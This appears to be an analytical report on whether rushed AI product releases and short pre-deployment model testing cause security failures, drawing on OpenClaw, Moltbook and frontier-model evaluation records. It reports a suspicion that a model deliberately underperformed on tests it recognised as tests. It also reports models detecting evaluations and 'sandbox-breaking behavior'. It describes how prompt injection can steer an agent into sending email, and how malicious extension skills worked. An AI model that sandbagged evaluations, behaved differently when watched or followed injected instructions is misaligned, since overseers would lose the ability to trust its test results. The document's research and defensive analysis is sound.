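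There is good evidence that OpenClaw's security work came late. IMDA, Singapore's media and technology regulator, says that OpenClaw launched with limited security controls. OpenClaw's security site describes a programme that starts with a threat model, followed by a manual review of the entire code scheduled for the second and third months. Microsoft's developers would have drawn up the threat model before writing the code. In *How OpenClaw Got Safer in Public*, an undated post on the OpenClaw site, Steinberger writes that releases "used to be just me". Now a second person is involved, every release has to pass set checks, and automated tests run the whole agent on each proposed change.

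It is less clear whether this release was rushed. Nobody expects a final security review for a weekend project, and Steinberger could not have known that his would have more than 100,000 users two months later. The norms of professional software began to apply at some point in January, when the code already existed and people were giving it their passwords, so in that sense the users rushed. The same could easily happen with other AI products, because a single developer can now publish something powerful and many people can adopt it before the developer has hired anyone.

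Many of the flaws were predictable because there were written warnings about them. Thirteen involved checking a sender's identity by display name or username, which people can change, instead of by permanent account number. Suwansathit and colleagues point out that every affected messaging platform documents the difference. In another case, OpenClaw shipped an option that bypassed a security check, even though its own documentation described the option as "less secure".

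OpenClaw had tests for some of this code, which checked that the agent accepted messages from anyone whose username was on the list. The developers wanted this behavior at the time. Once they understood the problem, they reversed one test so that it now passes only if the agent refuses the message. A team can test carefully and still miss a flaw like this if nobody asks who else might use the feature.

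### Which flaws more time would have fixed

Most of the flaws in these products are of kinds that existed before AI assistants. Colin Shea-Blymyer of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Fortune (2026) that the concerns about OpenClaw were classic ones, mainly mistakes about who or what is allowed to do what. The table sorts the flaws by kind.

| Kind of flaw | Where it appeared | Would a standard checklist have named it? | Would more time have fixed it? |
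|---|---|---|---|
| Missing access control | Moltbook, DeepSeek, OpenClaw | Yes | Yes, one instance at a time |
| Exposed secrets | Moltbook's messages, DeepSeek's logs, OpenClaw's stored passwords, Recall's first design | Yes | Mostly |
| Excessive permissions | OpenClaw | Yes | Yes, but the product would do less |
| Unvetted extensions | OpenClaw's marketplace | Yes | Partly, because vetting misses some |
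| Prompt injection | OpenClaw, and a risk for agents reading Moltbook | Only a checklist written for AI | No |

OX Security's *One Step Away From a Massive Data Breach* reports that OpenClaw, then called Moltbot, kept passwords and keys in unencrypted files, and that "deleted" ones could survive in backups. A developer could improve on that in a week. But an agent that reads someone's email needs some way to log in to the account, so an attacker who takes over the agent may get into the account too, even if the file is well encrypted.

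Extensions are also hard to vet. Attackers had already planted malicious add-ons in browsers and programming tools, so ClawHub's problem was easy to foresee. Some of its malicious skills hid harmful code inside code that otherwise worked. Others contained only instructions that led the user to install a malicious program from somewhere else. Stricter automatic screening catches more of these skills but also blocks honest authors. Steinberger reports that ClawHub's team closed more than 700 moderation cases in one month, and that around 460 of them were appeals from authors whom the automatic filter had wrongly flagged.

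Only 11 of the 470 advisories (2.3%) concern the text that the model reads, which is where prompt injection occurs. The count is a poor measure of prompt injection's share of the problem, because developers write advisories about things they can fix, and a weakness that every language model shares doesn't fit the format well. Some of the 11 describe particular routes by which outside text reached the model unchecked, such as the description of a chat channel. The developers could close those routes, but an agent that reads email has to let in text from strangers.

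Suwansathit and colleagues explain why the other protections don't help much here. OpenClaw checks each command against its rules before running it, but a successful prompt injection has already changed the model's decision about what to do. The resulting command therefore looks like an ordinary request from the agent. For example, if the rules allow the agent to send email, they also allow it to send an email that the injected prompt told it to send.

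Steinberger accepts that this comes with the product. An agent becomes dangerous when it can access private data, read material from strangers and send messages out, and people want OpenClaw because it does all three. He says stronger models have become better at handling suspicious text when the software labels it as untrusted, though an attacker who can keep trying may still get through. The NCSC published its advice on prompt injection several weeks before most people installed OpenClaw, so a reviewer could have cited it. An honest reviewer would have recommended removing some of the agent's powers, because no amount of extra testing would have been a substitute.

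### Naming a flaw is easier than finding it

A reviewer who recommended checking OpenClaw's access controls in December 2025 would have been right, but that advice alone would have made the project hardly any safer. Somebody still had to find where the controls failed, in a project that later grew to more than 16,000 code files.

In *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how well ordinary tools would have detected security flaws in OpenClaw. They collected 446 published OpenClaw advisories that they could link to the code at fault. The largest group, with 77, was authorization bypass, in which the software lets people do things they have no permission to do. The researchers describe such flaws as "ordinary software faults", made worse by how much power the agent has. They then ran two widely used scanners on the code as it stood before each fix.

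The two scanners together caught the flaws in 68 of the 217 most recent advisories, or 31.3%. That figure is probably too high, because Zhang and colleagues counted a hit whenever a scanner flagged anything in a file that the developers later changed to fix the flaw, even though the warning could have been about something else on another line. One scanner missed all 15 flaws in a well-known class involving file shortcuts. The tools look for mistakes typical of websites, and an agent's code does different things.

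The researchers then wrote new rules based on OpenClaw's earlier flaws. With these rules, one scanner caught 66.8% of the later flaws and the other caught 75.1%. So the flaws follow patterns that written rules can capture, but somebody first had to find more than 200 flaws by other means. The rules also raise many false alarms. When Zhang and colleagues checked 50 warnings about the June 2026 version by hand, only 6 were real.

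These products failed in two predictable ways. DeepSeek and Moltbook each had one large security hole that an outsider found in minutes, and missing it is hard to excuse. In OpenClaw, a reviewer could have predicted the kinds of flaw almost perfectly but would still have needed months to find them all. Better design would have shortened that work. Suwansathit and colleagues argue that a single shared identity check, written and audited once, would have prevented all thirteen flaws involving changeable names. Instead, the developers of each messaging connection wrote their own check.

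### The products nobody wrote about

All of these examples are products that failed. To know whether rushing makes failure more likely, we would also need to know how many rushed products were fine and how often careful ones failed. Suppose journalists report ten AI security failures in a year, and eight involve rushed products. If eight in ten of all AI products are rushed, we would expect about that many even if rushing made no difference.

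Incident reports can't supply the missing numbers, because researchers don't usually publish posts about products they found secure. Wiz says it examined DeepSeek because the company was making news, and it became interested in Moltbook for the same reason. depthfirst titled its account "Hacking the Hottest Agent in Tech". Wiz, depthfirst, Koi and OX Security all sell security products, so they have a reason to pick famous targets and describe what they find dramatically. There is little reason to doubt their findings, and developers confirmed several by fixing the flaws, but what they examined is a poor sample of AI products.

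Popularity also inflates vulnerability counts. Steinberger calls every CVE against OpenClaw "a career trophy". By OpenClaw's own figures, people had filed 1,309 security reports by 30 April. The developers published 535 and closed 746 as invalid, and they rejected 95 of the 109 reports labelled critical. They were judging reports on their own work, but even the 535 they accepted partly reflect how many people were looking for flaws.

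Moltbook and OpenClaw each began with one person and no security team. A large AI laboratory has specialists who can object to a launch, so these two failures are weak evidence about how such a laboratory would behave under a deadline. Recall is better evidence because it came from a large company, but it is a single case.

A fair test would compare the number of flaws in AI products built at different speeds or with different amounts of security work, but no such published comparison is known. *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (2026) compared related products and found that 113 of 205 attacks on one of them, QClaw, succeeded. It did not measure how quickly developers built the products or how much security work they did first.

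## Which security work can run at release speed, and which cannot

Whether a security task can keep pace with frequent releases depends on how much work each additional release adds and whether a skilled person has to do it. A scanner can check a code change in minutes, but deciding which powers to give an AI agent may take weeks of argument.

| Security work | What each further release adds | Main limit |
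|---|---|---|
| Automated checks on code changes | Minutes of computer time | They find only known kinds of mistake |
| Safe languages and components | Almost nothing after the switch | Old code stays as it was |
| Narrow permissions and isolation | Little, unless the product gains a new power | Adding them late is expensive |
| Gradual rollout and quick reversal | Some days of watching | Nobody can take back stolen data |
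| Threat modelling | Little for a small update, a lot for a new product | It needs people who know the product |
| Architecture | Nothing while the design is sound, months if it isn't | Customers come to depend on the design |
| Defence against prompt injection | New attack tests for each model | No complete fix exists |
| Judging unclear findings | More work with every finding | Skilled people's time |

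### Work that carries over from one release to the next

When a developer submits a change, tools can scan it for known mistakes, look for passwords left in the code, check its dependencies for published vulnerabilities and run the product's tests. If a check fails, the tools block the change. The checks take the same few minutes whether the company releases weekly or yearly.

Scanners can be worth having even if they perform poorly at first. The scanners that missed most of OpenClaw's flaws caught most of the later ones after researchers wrote rules based on the earlier flaws. Each flaw a person finds can become a check on every later change.

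Memory-safe languages work even better than scanners because they prevent mistakes that a scanner would have to catch. In *SoK*, Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026) reviewed the evidence on AI in vulnerability research and graded 15 proposed defences, giving only memory-safe languages the top grade. In Android, memory errors have kept falling as a share of vulnerabilities, to below 20% in 2025.

Permissions also carry over when the model changes. An email assistant that has no way to send mail still can't send it after getting a new model. Isolation carries over too, and it keeps an attacker who takes over a risky component from reaching the rest of the system. Chrome's engineers put pages from different websites into separate processes, and reports of flaws that let one site get at another's data fell from nine to two in six months. Those numbers are tiny, but Lbath and colleagues found no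 measured outcomes at all for least privilege. Attacks that failed because a permission was missing are hard to count, so the lack of measurements is a poor reason to grant more permissions.

A company can also release a new version gradually. It might give the version to 1% of users, watch for problems, and widen the release over several days, keeping the old version ready to restore. This works well for crashes and obvious malfunctions. It works less well for security, because a data thief tries to avoid causing visible problems, and an attacker with a new technique can wait until everybody has the new version. Moltbook could not have recovered stolen login tokens by going back to an earlier version.

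Fixes that are written quickly also have to reach users quickly. Lbath and colleagues cite a study of 8.4 million vulnerable machines in which silent updates took 27 days to patch half the machines and manual updates took 41. They found no measurement of whether more frequent releases help by themselves.

### Work that needs someone to think

Threat modelling is slow the first time because the team has to imagine how strangers will misuse something that nobody has used yet. For a small update, the team can look only at what changed. But a small code change can introduce many new threats. For example, a developer can connect a chatbot to a customer's bank account in an afternoon, which makes most of the old threat model useless.

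Architectural mistakes take the longest to undo, as Microsoft found with Recall. AI may eventually speed up these fixes, but Lbath and colleagues note that adding isolation to existing software still takes engineering effort for each component. They found no evaluation of AI agents that add isolation beyond single components.

Prompt injection can also affect the AI tools that might defend against it. A security team may use an AI model to read its logs, the records of what happened on its systems, and an attacker can often insert text into those logs. Lbath and colleagues list one experiment in which researchers misled a model this way. A company can and should automatically test each new model against old attacks, but passing is weak evidence that the model will resist new ones.

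Unclear findings may be the most common problem. When a tool or an outside researcher reports a possible flaw, someone has to work out whether it is real, how bad it is and what a fix might break. The quality of these reports varies widely. About 5% of the reports that the open-source project curl received in 2025 were valid, compared with 97% of those in a recent batch at wolfSSL, which makes encryption software. Automated judges help but make mistakes. On one benchmark, an AI model's verdict on whether a fix was correct matched a careful human reading 85% of the time. In a separate test, AI systems sorting security alerts missed at least 40.4% of the real attacks in one scenario.

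Testing a trained model for dangerous abilities is slow as well, partly because most of it has to wait until the model exists.

### When changes arrive faster than people can review them

Suppose a team can review 120 code changes a week and receives 100, so it keeps up. Then its developers start using AI tools and submit 250 a week. The team can still review only 120, so the backlog grows by 130 a week and reaches 1,300 after ten weeks.

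If the company holds those changes back, a change that joins the queue at the end of the tenth week waits almost eleven weeks for a reviewer. If it releases them anyway, its releases are now rushed, and 52% of its changes reach users without the review it used to require.

Now suppose that automated checks can clear 60% of the changes without human review. That removes 150 changes a week and leaves 100 for a team that can review 120, so the queue stops growing. If the checks also clear 60% of the backlog, 520 old changes remain, and the team can work through them in 26 weeks with its 20 spare reviews a week.

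The margin is thin, though. The team falls behind again if the checks clear less than 52% of the changes, or if the developers submit more than 300 a week. The changes that the checks can't clear are probably also harder to review. If each takes a quarter longer, the team can review only 96 a week, and the queue grows by four a week.

All this assumes that the changes the checks clear are safe. If one cleared change in fifty has a serious flaw, three flawed changes a week go out without anyone reading them. The company could use ten of its spare reviews each week on a random sample of cleared changes. At that error rate, a careful reviewer would find a flawed one about every five weeks, which is often enough to show that the checks need improvement.

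In real projects, the amount of new code can exceed what reviewers can check by much more than this. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026), a study of AI-written code in public projects, describes a compiler project at Anthropic in which Claude added nearly 500,000 lines within a few weeks. Mozilla, which had a large organisation to check the code, added far less in an average six-week Firefox release in the early 2010s. The researchers think people are unlikely to thoroughly review all the code that AI tools produce at this speed.

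### Flaws in AI-written code

If AI-written code were unusually safe, less review might be fine. The evidence so far gives no reason to assume that.

Georgia Tech's security lab, SSLab, tracks published vulnerabilities that came from AI-written code. According to its *About Vibe Security Radar*, the researchers start with the change that fixed a flaw, trace the faulty lines back to the change that introduced them, and look for signs that an AI tool wrote it. AI models then check whether that change caused the flaw.

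Georgia Tech SSLab's tracker, *Vibe Security Radar*, attributes 78 CVEs to AI-written code between 1 May 2025 and 24 March 2026, and rates 43 of them critical or high. One is a changeable-name flaw in OpenClaw's code for the messaging app Feishu. The tracker links that code to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. The monthly count rose from 6 in January 2026 to 15 in February and at least 35 in March, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*.

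Dividing the lab's 78 cases by the 46,831 advisories it scanned does not give the share of flaws that AI causes, because only 24% of the advisories came with a fix, which the lab needs to trace a flaw's origin. Developers also often remove the signs that an AI tool wrote the code. In The Register's *Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure*, Hanqing Zhao, one of the researchers, gave the example of OpenClaw, which had more than 300 advisories and looked heavily AI-written, though the lab could confirm only about 20 cases. Zhao estimates that the true total is five to ten times the lab's count.

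Attribution can also err in the other direction, because authorship labels in code repositories are self-declared and a tool can share its name with a person (*Agents on the Patch Path*, 2026). Even with correct attribution, the count may be rising because developers are using AI for more of their code, because more people are looking for flaws, or because the code is getting worse. Telling these causes apart would also require a count of how much AI-written code there is.

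Direct tests of AI-written code have found very different rates of security flaws. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) summarises a study by Wessling in which 45% of AI-written samples failed security tests, with newer and larger models doing no better. It also cites Schreiber and Tippe, who scanned 7,703 files attributed to AI in public projects and found at least one known type of weakness in 12.1% of them, with Python code doing worst. A test designed to provoke security mistakes will find more of them than a scan of ordinary files, because many of those files do nothing sensitive and a scan misses flaws that its rules don't cover. Neither figure shows how human programmers would have done on the same work, and the models in use at the end of 2026 are newer than those studied.

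How developers treat AI-written code may matter as much as the code itself. The same paper cites Ji and colleagues, who found that developers rate AI-written code as more secure than human-written code, despite evidence to the contrary, and skip critical review. If developers did this in the invented example, nobody would notice the shortage of reviewers.

One response is to put the security requirements in the AI tool's instructions. In *Constitutional Spec-Driven Development*, Marri (2026) wrote 15 rules for a banking application. For example, database queries must keep user input separate from commands, and every request for data must check the user's permissions. The tool had to follow these rules while writing the code, and a table recorded where the code met each one. Marri reports 73% fewer security defects than with unconstrained AI generation, and a first secure version in 56% less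 time.

This evidence is promising but very limited. A single developer built one demonstration application in two weeks, and Marri both designed and evaluated the method. The approach suits well-understood mistakes, such as the missing access rules at Moltbook, and a company can reuse the rules on its next product. Someone still has to do the threat modelling to decide which rules to write.

### How long fixes take and how soon attacks begin

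Lbath and colleagues measured fix times in a sample of 1,417 advisories from the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that passes researchers' vulnerability reports to the companies responsible for the affected software. The median time from report to fix was between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026.

The programme gives companies 120 days, so the steady median may reflect the deadline more than how fast companies could work. Also, none of the sampled advisories credits an AI system with the discovery. Some Chrome reports do, and the median for those reports in 2026 was 16 to 26 days, compared with 36 to 45 days for outside reports. The programme's latest quarter had its longest median, 148 days, but it covers only 28 fixed cases.

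A median of fixed cases also leaves out unfixed flaws, so it could stay flat while more and more reports went unanswered. *Linux Kernel Recency Matters, CVE Severity Doesn't, and History Fades* (2026) corrects for this with survival analysis, a standard method that keeps an open flaw in the data as "not fixed so far".

To measure how quickly attacks follow a flaw's publication, Lbath and colleagues used CISA's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities, which lists a flaw once there is reliable evidence that someone has exploited it. Among flaws listed within 90 days of their CVE's publication, the median time to listing was two to five days in every year from 2022 to 2026. Attacks were already fast in 2022 and had not noticeably sped up by 2026.

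Industry sources report a steep fall in the time between a flaw's disclosure and its exploitation. Tom's Hardware's *AI shrinks zero-day exploit time from a year to a single day* cites figures from Zero Day Clock, a website created by Sergej Epp of the security company Sysdig. Zero Day Clock's *Methodology* gives a median of 771 days for flaws numbered in 2018, 5.3 days for 2023 and zero for 2025. Qualys' *The Broken Physics of Remediation* puts the average at minus one day, meaning that attacks begin, on average, a day before disclosure.

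These figures conflict partly because people time different events. An "exploit" can be a program that demonstrates an attack or an actual attack on a victim. Zero Day Clock has described its measure as the time to the "first working exploit", but its methodology counts confirmed attacks. In *Zero Day Clock*, Jericho (2026), who works on a competing database, noticed a similar inconsistency and also objects to using a CVE's publication date as the date of disclosure. CVE-1999-0145, for instance, describes a flaw that became public in 1983.

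The recorded dates of attacks are also unreliable. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026), in *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?*, examined 3,756 exploitation dates and found that 2,401 were the day a catalogue listed the flaw. CISA's catalogue opened on 3 November 2021 with 287 entries. If attackers started using a flaw a week after its disclosure in June 2018, and the catalogue listed it the day it opened, the record shows a delay of more than 1,200 days. For older flaws, Zero Day Clock tries to correct this with dates from a database of exploit code, but only where that database has an earlier date.

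Recent years have the opposite problem, because their slower attacks haven't happened yet. Suppose that every year half of the exploited flaws are first attacked within a week and the other half after two years. In May 2026, the known exploited flaws from 2018 would include both kinds, but those from 2026 would include only the quick ones. The median time to attack would appear to fall sharply even though attackers' behavior hadn't changed. At the time of an audit in May 2026, Zero Day Clock's figure for that year was based on only 44 flaws.

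The median depends heavily on how flaws are grouped. In *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, Garrity (2026) found a median of 80 days for the first half of 2026, while Zero Day Clock has zero, even though Garrity works for VulnCheck, whose catalogue is one of Zero Day Clock's main sources. Garrity included all flaws with first evidence of attack in that period, even old ones, whereas Zero Day Clock groups flaws by the year in their CVE number.

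Garrity's median did fall, from 120 days in 2025, so there may be some real acceleration. But the share of exploited flaws that attackers used on or before the day of publication also fell, from about 29% in 2025 to 23%. *State of Exploitation 2026* (Garrity, 2026) put that share at 23.6% in 2024, so the rise in 2025 may have been temporary. The number of flaws attacked within 31 days was about 200 in the first half of 2026, much the same as in 2024 and 2025.

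There is better evidence that attacks sped up before AI could have caused it. Lbath and colleagues cite the security company Mandiant, which found that attacks began an average of 63 days after a patch in 2018 and 2019, but 5 days after in 2023. AI systems were not yet finding vulnerabilities in real software in 2023.

The roughly 100 days it takes to fix a flaw usually don't overlap with the few days it takes to attack it, so the difference doesn't mean that defenders always lose. Under coordinated disclosure, the company repairs the flaw in private, and the details become public when the fix is ready. Attackers then race against the people who have to install the fix. According to Verizon figures in the same review, organisations had fully dealt with only 26% of known exploited vulnerabilities in 2025. A company that hosts its own AI product has an advantage because it can install a fix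 for everybody at once.

### Whether AI helps defenders enough

Defenders may have an advantage because a company can run an AI system on its own code before release, as often as it likes, and fix flaws before anyone else sees them. Lbath and colleagues report that three vendors shipped many times more fixes after scanning their own code. The number of CVEs that vendors and projects published for their own software rose 2.8 times in 2026, against 1.6 times for those that third parties published. Lbath and colleagues take this as a sign that the owners of code have gained most from AI so far, although few of these records list the tool that found the flaw.

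The flaws that AI models report are often real. Independent firms confirmed 90.6% of the 1,752 findings they assessed from Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Garrity reports that attackers had used only 14 of 1,061 flaws attributed to AI-assisted discovery, or 1.3%, about the same rate as for other flaws. Garrity expects wider access to advanced models to favour defenders for now.

Fixes are harder to judge. OpenAI reports that it had to reverse only 0.53% of the fixes from one automated system. But that rate can miss incomplete fixes, because people reverse a fix when it breaks something, and a fix that only partly removes the flaw may break nothing. Human programmers also write incomplete fixes; about 7% of the 4,080 security fixes in an older study failed to remove the vulnerability completely.

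*Certifying Ghosts* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2026) argues that fixing vulnerabilities at human pace has become an "unwinnable race". The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act requires that a product have no known exploitable vulnerabilities when it goes on sale. But if an AI agent can find a hidden flaw a week later for around $100, the unchanged product becomes exploitable and the earlier check means little. The paper concludes that AI agents must test and defend products continuously.

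The point about one-time checks is strong, and it applies especially to AI products, whose makers often change them after launch. The claim that the race is unwinnable is weaker, because the paper's figures for the shrinking time to exploit are the same as Zero Day Clock's and have the same problems. Mayoral-Vilches also works for Alias Robotics, which develops the kind of defensive agent the paper recommends.

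In Zero Day Clock's *The Signatories*, Epp argues that attackers have a more basic advantage because they can verify their results more easily than defenders. An attacker's AI can try an attack and see at once whether it worked, while a defender has to show that a fix removes the flaw and breaks nothing else. In demonstrations, Mythos Preview used public browser patches to build working attacks within hours. Withholding such models from the public delays attackers only by months, judging by how quickly freely downloadable models have followed.

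In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, Lohn (2025) collected nine existing arguments that attackers have the advantage, such as needing only one success, and nine that defenders do, such as deciding what the systems look like. He considered how AI might change each argument and found no single answer. That is probably right for cybersecurity as a whole, but we can say more about particular defenders because the evidence on who gets flaws fixed is quite lopsided.

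Outside maintainers, many of them volunteers, have fixed only a small share of the AI findings that people sent them in bulk. By November 2026 they had fixed 165 of the 3,216 reports that Anthropic sent directly, or 5%, and about a quarter of those that a security firm had reviewed first. But they had fixed 82 of 87 reports from Google's Big Sleep, which sends fewer and more carefully selected findings. Some of the bulk reports are recent and may still get a fix. But the problem began before AI models were finding flaws, when maintainers fixed only 26% of an older automated system's reports within 90 days. A project with two people to read a thousand correct reports can't keep up, just as the review team can't with 250 changes a week.

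A large AI developer can use AI to close much of the security gap in its conventional software if it scans its own code, employs people to judge the results and controls its own servers. A start-up that builds on dozens of volunteer-run packages depends on the volunteers to fix flaws in them, and they may not have read the vulnerability reports yet.

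## How long AI models are tested before release

Many tests of a trained model take place in the last weeks before launch, because most can't start until the model exists. Some companies bring in outside testers, including government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and private organisations such as METR, which measures how well models can act on their own, and Apollo Research, which tests for deception.

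Outside testers assess how dangerous a model could be if misused, whether it misbehaves when given the chance, and how easily its safeguards fail. Before OpenAI released GPT-5, for example, SecureBio tested it for biological risks and METR tested whether it could sabotage work or copy itself, according to the Future of Life Institute (2025). Testers often get a *snapshot*, a copy of the model saved during training, which can differ from the released version.

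### Why testing takes calendar time

Tests can take much longer to build than to run. The UK institute spent five months building a simulated company network for models to attack, and expected it to defeat every model released in 2026. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts, with a median run of about 15 hours. Building a harder test could take months and be expensive. A tough hacking test may need unpublished flaws, and a tester quoted in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* says that a single one can cost $50,000 to $100,000.

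Next, testers have to draw out the model's full abilities, a process called *elicitation*. A model may fail a task only because it lacks the right tools or instructions, and a determined user might supply them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reports that the model did more than twice as well on one automated test with experimental supporting software as with the company's standard software. A tester with time to try only the standard software would have badly underestimated the model.

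Some results also need explaining. OpenAI's own biology tests showed little progress from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra, while the outside firm Sequitur Research found large improvements. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, suspects that the model recognized some of the tests as tests and deliberately underperformed. Testing this explanation would require new experiments.

If testers find a serious problem, the company has to fix it and someone has to test the fix. In June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the US government restricted the model, reportedly because Amazon had found a way around its hacking safeguards. The restrictions ended 18 days later, after Anthropic worked with the government on a system to block such attempts, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*. Negotiation probably took up some of that time, but if a tester finds a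 problem like this at the end of a one-week test, the company has no time to fix it before launch.

Hiring more staff speeds up testing only up to a point. Researchers told Axios that they often share one connection to the model with other testers, and that its usage is capped. For example, if a testing organization needs 6,000 long runs and the cap allows 500 a day, the runs will take 12 days however many people it employs.

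*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) concludes that testers given one to three weeks can often find only the obvious weaknesses. They can run existing tests and try familiar tricks, but they usually can't design new tests, adapt old ones or repeat those that failed.

### The periods on record

Companies have no standard way of reporting how long outsiders had to test a model before release. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the blogger miclchen, collects the published figures, quoting testers' reports and companies' system cards (the safety reports that accompany new models). An AI model did the research for the list, and miclchen spot-checked it. Anthropic's system card confirms the three-day figure for Opus 4.6, and METR's own account, preserved by Longterm Wiki, confirms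 that METR received GPT-4.5 a week before release. The figures for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 come from the companies' own answers to the Future of Life Institute.

| Model and release | Outside tester | Documented period | What the period measures | Weekdays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | Invited experts | About 7 months | First recruitment to launch | Unknown |
| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 6 days | First access to end of testing | 5 |
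| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days | Access | 5 |
| o3, April 2025 | METR | 15 days (OpenAI) or three weeks (METR) | Work | 10 to 15 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, 2025 | Unnamed | Over 3 weeks, at most 5 | Longest continuous access | 15 to 25 |
| Grok 4, 2025 | Unnamed | Over 5 weeks | Longest access | Over 25 |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | Three weeks | Work | About 15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK institute | 7 days | First access to launch | 5 |
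| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | Two weeks | Work | About 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK institute | 8 days | Testing | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK institute | 3 working days | Testing | 3 |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days | Testing | 6 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | UK institute | None, reportedly | Access before launch | 0 |
| Claude Mythos 5.2, November 2026 | UK institute, METR, Frontier Design | Not known | | |
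| GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | UK institute, Irregular, SecureBio, Sequitur Research | Not known | | |

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI gives a benchmark for testing time, describing at least 20 business days as appropriate for most risks and test methods. The code is voluntary and came out on 10 July 2025, as CSET notes, so it didn't exist when OpenAI released GPT-4, o1, GPT-4.5 and o3.

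Of the periods in the table that are known in weekdays, only Grok 4's clearly meets the benchmark, though Gemini 2.5 Pro's may too. GPT-5's comes close. METR received its first version of the model exactly 20 weekdays before the launch but did its work in three weeks, and OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that no outside tester had continuous access for more than three weeks. The UK institute had three days with Opus 4.6, less than a sixth of the benchmark.

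The benchmark of 20 business days is a judgement. No known published experiment measures how much more testers find in the fourth week than in the second. AEF-1, a separate standard for outside testing, also uses 20 business days, but only for "substantially novel systems". The code also lets a company skip outside testing for a model already shown to be as safe as an earlier one. This is sensible if companies release minor updates every month.

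### Access is not the same as work

Testers can have access to a model for longer than they spend working on it. CAISI had a one-week window for Claude Opus 4.5, which included "at least 2–3 days" of trying to break its safeguards. Staff might have spent the rest of the week preparing tests, writing up results or working on another company's model.

The table mixes these measures, so it can't show a steady decline from months to days, though people often read the history that way. GPT-4's seven months are counted from when OpenAI began recruiting experts, and it isn't clear when any of them first used the model. METR's periods grew from about a week for o1-preview and GPT-4.5 to three weeks for GPT-5, then fell to two weeks for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The UK institute's time with Anthropic's models did shrink in early 2026, but that comparison covers only three models.

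Undisclosed periods make any trend even less certain. Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba mentioned no outside testing for the models that the Future of Life Institute examined. A company that gave testers four days has little reason to disclose it, so the true average may be lower than the table suggests. But testers may be more likely to mention a period if it was unusually short. xAI, which makes Grok, reports the longest period of access in the table but doesn't name its testers, so outsiders can't ask them how they used the time.

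Public accounts of the newest models are clearer about who tested them than about how long the testing took. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) names three outside testers, including the UK institute, but gives no dates. Two months earlier, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, the institute had reportedly received no access to Mythos 5.1 before launch, though similar US organisations had.

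### Signs that short periods matter

Apollo Research received an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and another two days later. Anthropic released the model on 5 February. In preliminary testing, Apollo found no egregious misbehaviour, but the model often remarked that it was being tested. Apollo decided that it couldn't learn much about the model's real tendencies without substantial further experiments, which would have taken a long time to develop, so it gave no formal assessment. Apollo and Anthropic wrote in their summary that the testing should not count as evidence for or against the model's *alignment*, meaning how well its behaviour matches what its developers intend.

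Anthropic released the model without an answer from one of its outside testers. This is good evidence that a few days can be too short, but it doesn't show that 20 business days would have been enough. It's unclear from the published summary whether Apollo asked for more time.

The UK institute did reach conclusions about the same model in its three days, partly because it tested a narrower question, whether Opus 4.6 would sabotage AI safety research. It found no case of sabotage. But when the institute showed the model a test conversation and a real one, the model picked out the test 80% of the time, compared with 72% for the better of Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Opus 4.6 mentioned being tested in only 2.3% of its conversations, compared with about 11% for each of those earlier models. A model that can recognise tests but rarely mentions them is harder to judge from good behaviour, and the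 institute listed this among the limits of its findings.

An older case suggests that some dangers take months to find. In April 2025, eight people who worked at OpenAI or tested its models complained that they now got "just days" for tests that used to take months. TechBriefly's *OpenAI speeds AI testing, sparks safety concerns* (2025) reports their claim that testers had six months with GPT-4 and discovered some concerning abilities only after two months, about twice the EU benchmark.

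This account is second-hand and doesn't say what the abilities were. GPT-4's testers also started almost from scratch, and a tester using today's tests might find the same abilities in a week. But anyone testing a new kind of ability starts from scratch, so the case is still a reason to give testers more time when a model is much more capable than the last one.

Testers were still complaining in July 2026, when some told Axios they were getting days instead of weeks for testing. Former METR researcher Lawrence Chan blamed the voluntary arrangement, under which testers depend on companies for access and "have to stay on their good side". Testers have an interest in asking for more time, but that dependence also gives them a reason to complain less.

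### The companies' reply

Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, answered the 2025 complaints by saying the company had "a good balance" between speed and thoroughness. The developers' published reports support the stronger reply that the last few days before launch are a poor measure of how much testing a model received.

Anthropic tested several snapshots of Opus 4.6 during training, including versions without safety training, and counted the highest score any of them achieved. In an automated audit, another AI model then probed Opus 4.6 for bad behaviour in about 2,400 investigations. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes new rounds of automated attacks, repeat tests of tricks that had worked before, and a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks.

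Automated testing is better than manual review at catching rare behaviour. Suppose a model does something dangerous in one conversation out of 2,000. A person who reads 200 conversations has about a 10% chance of seeing it, while a set of 2,400 automated conversations has about a 70% chance of including it. A company can also run the same automated tests on every new version, which suits a fast release schedule.

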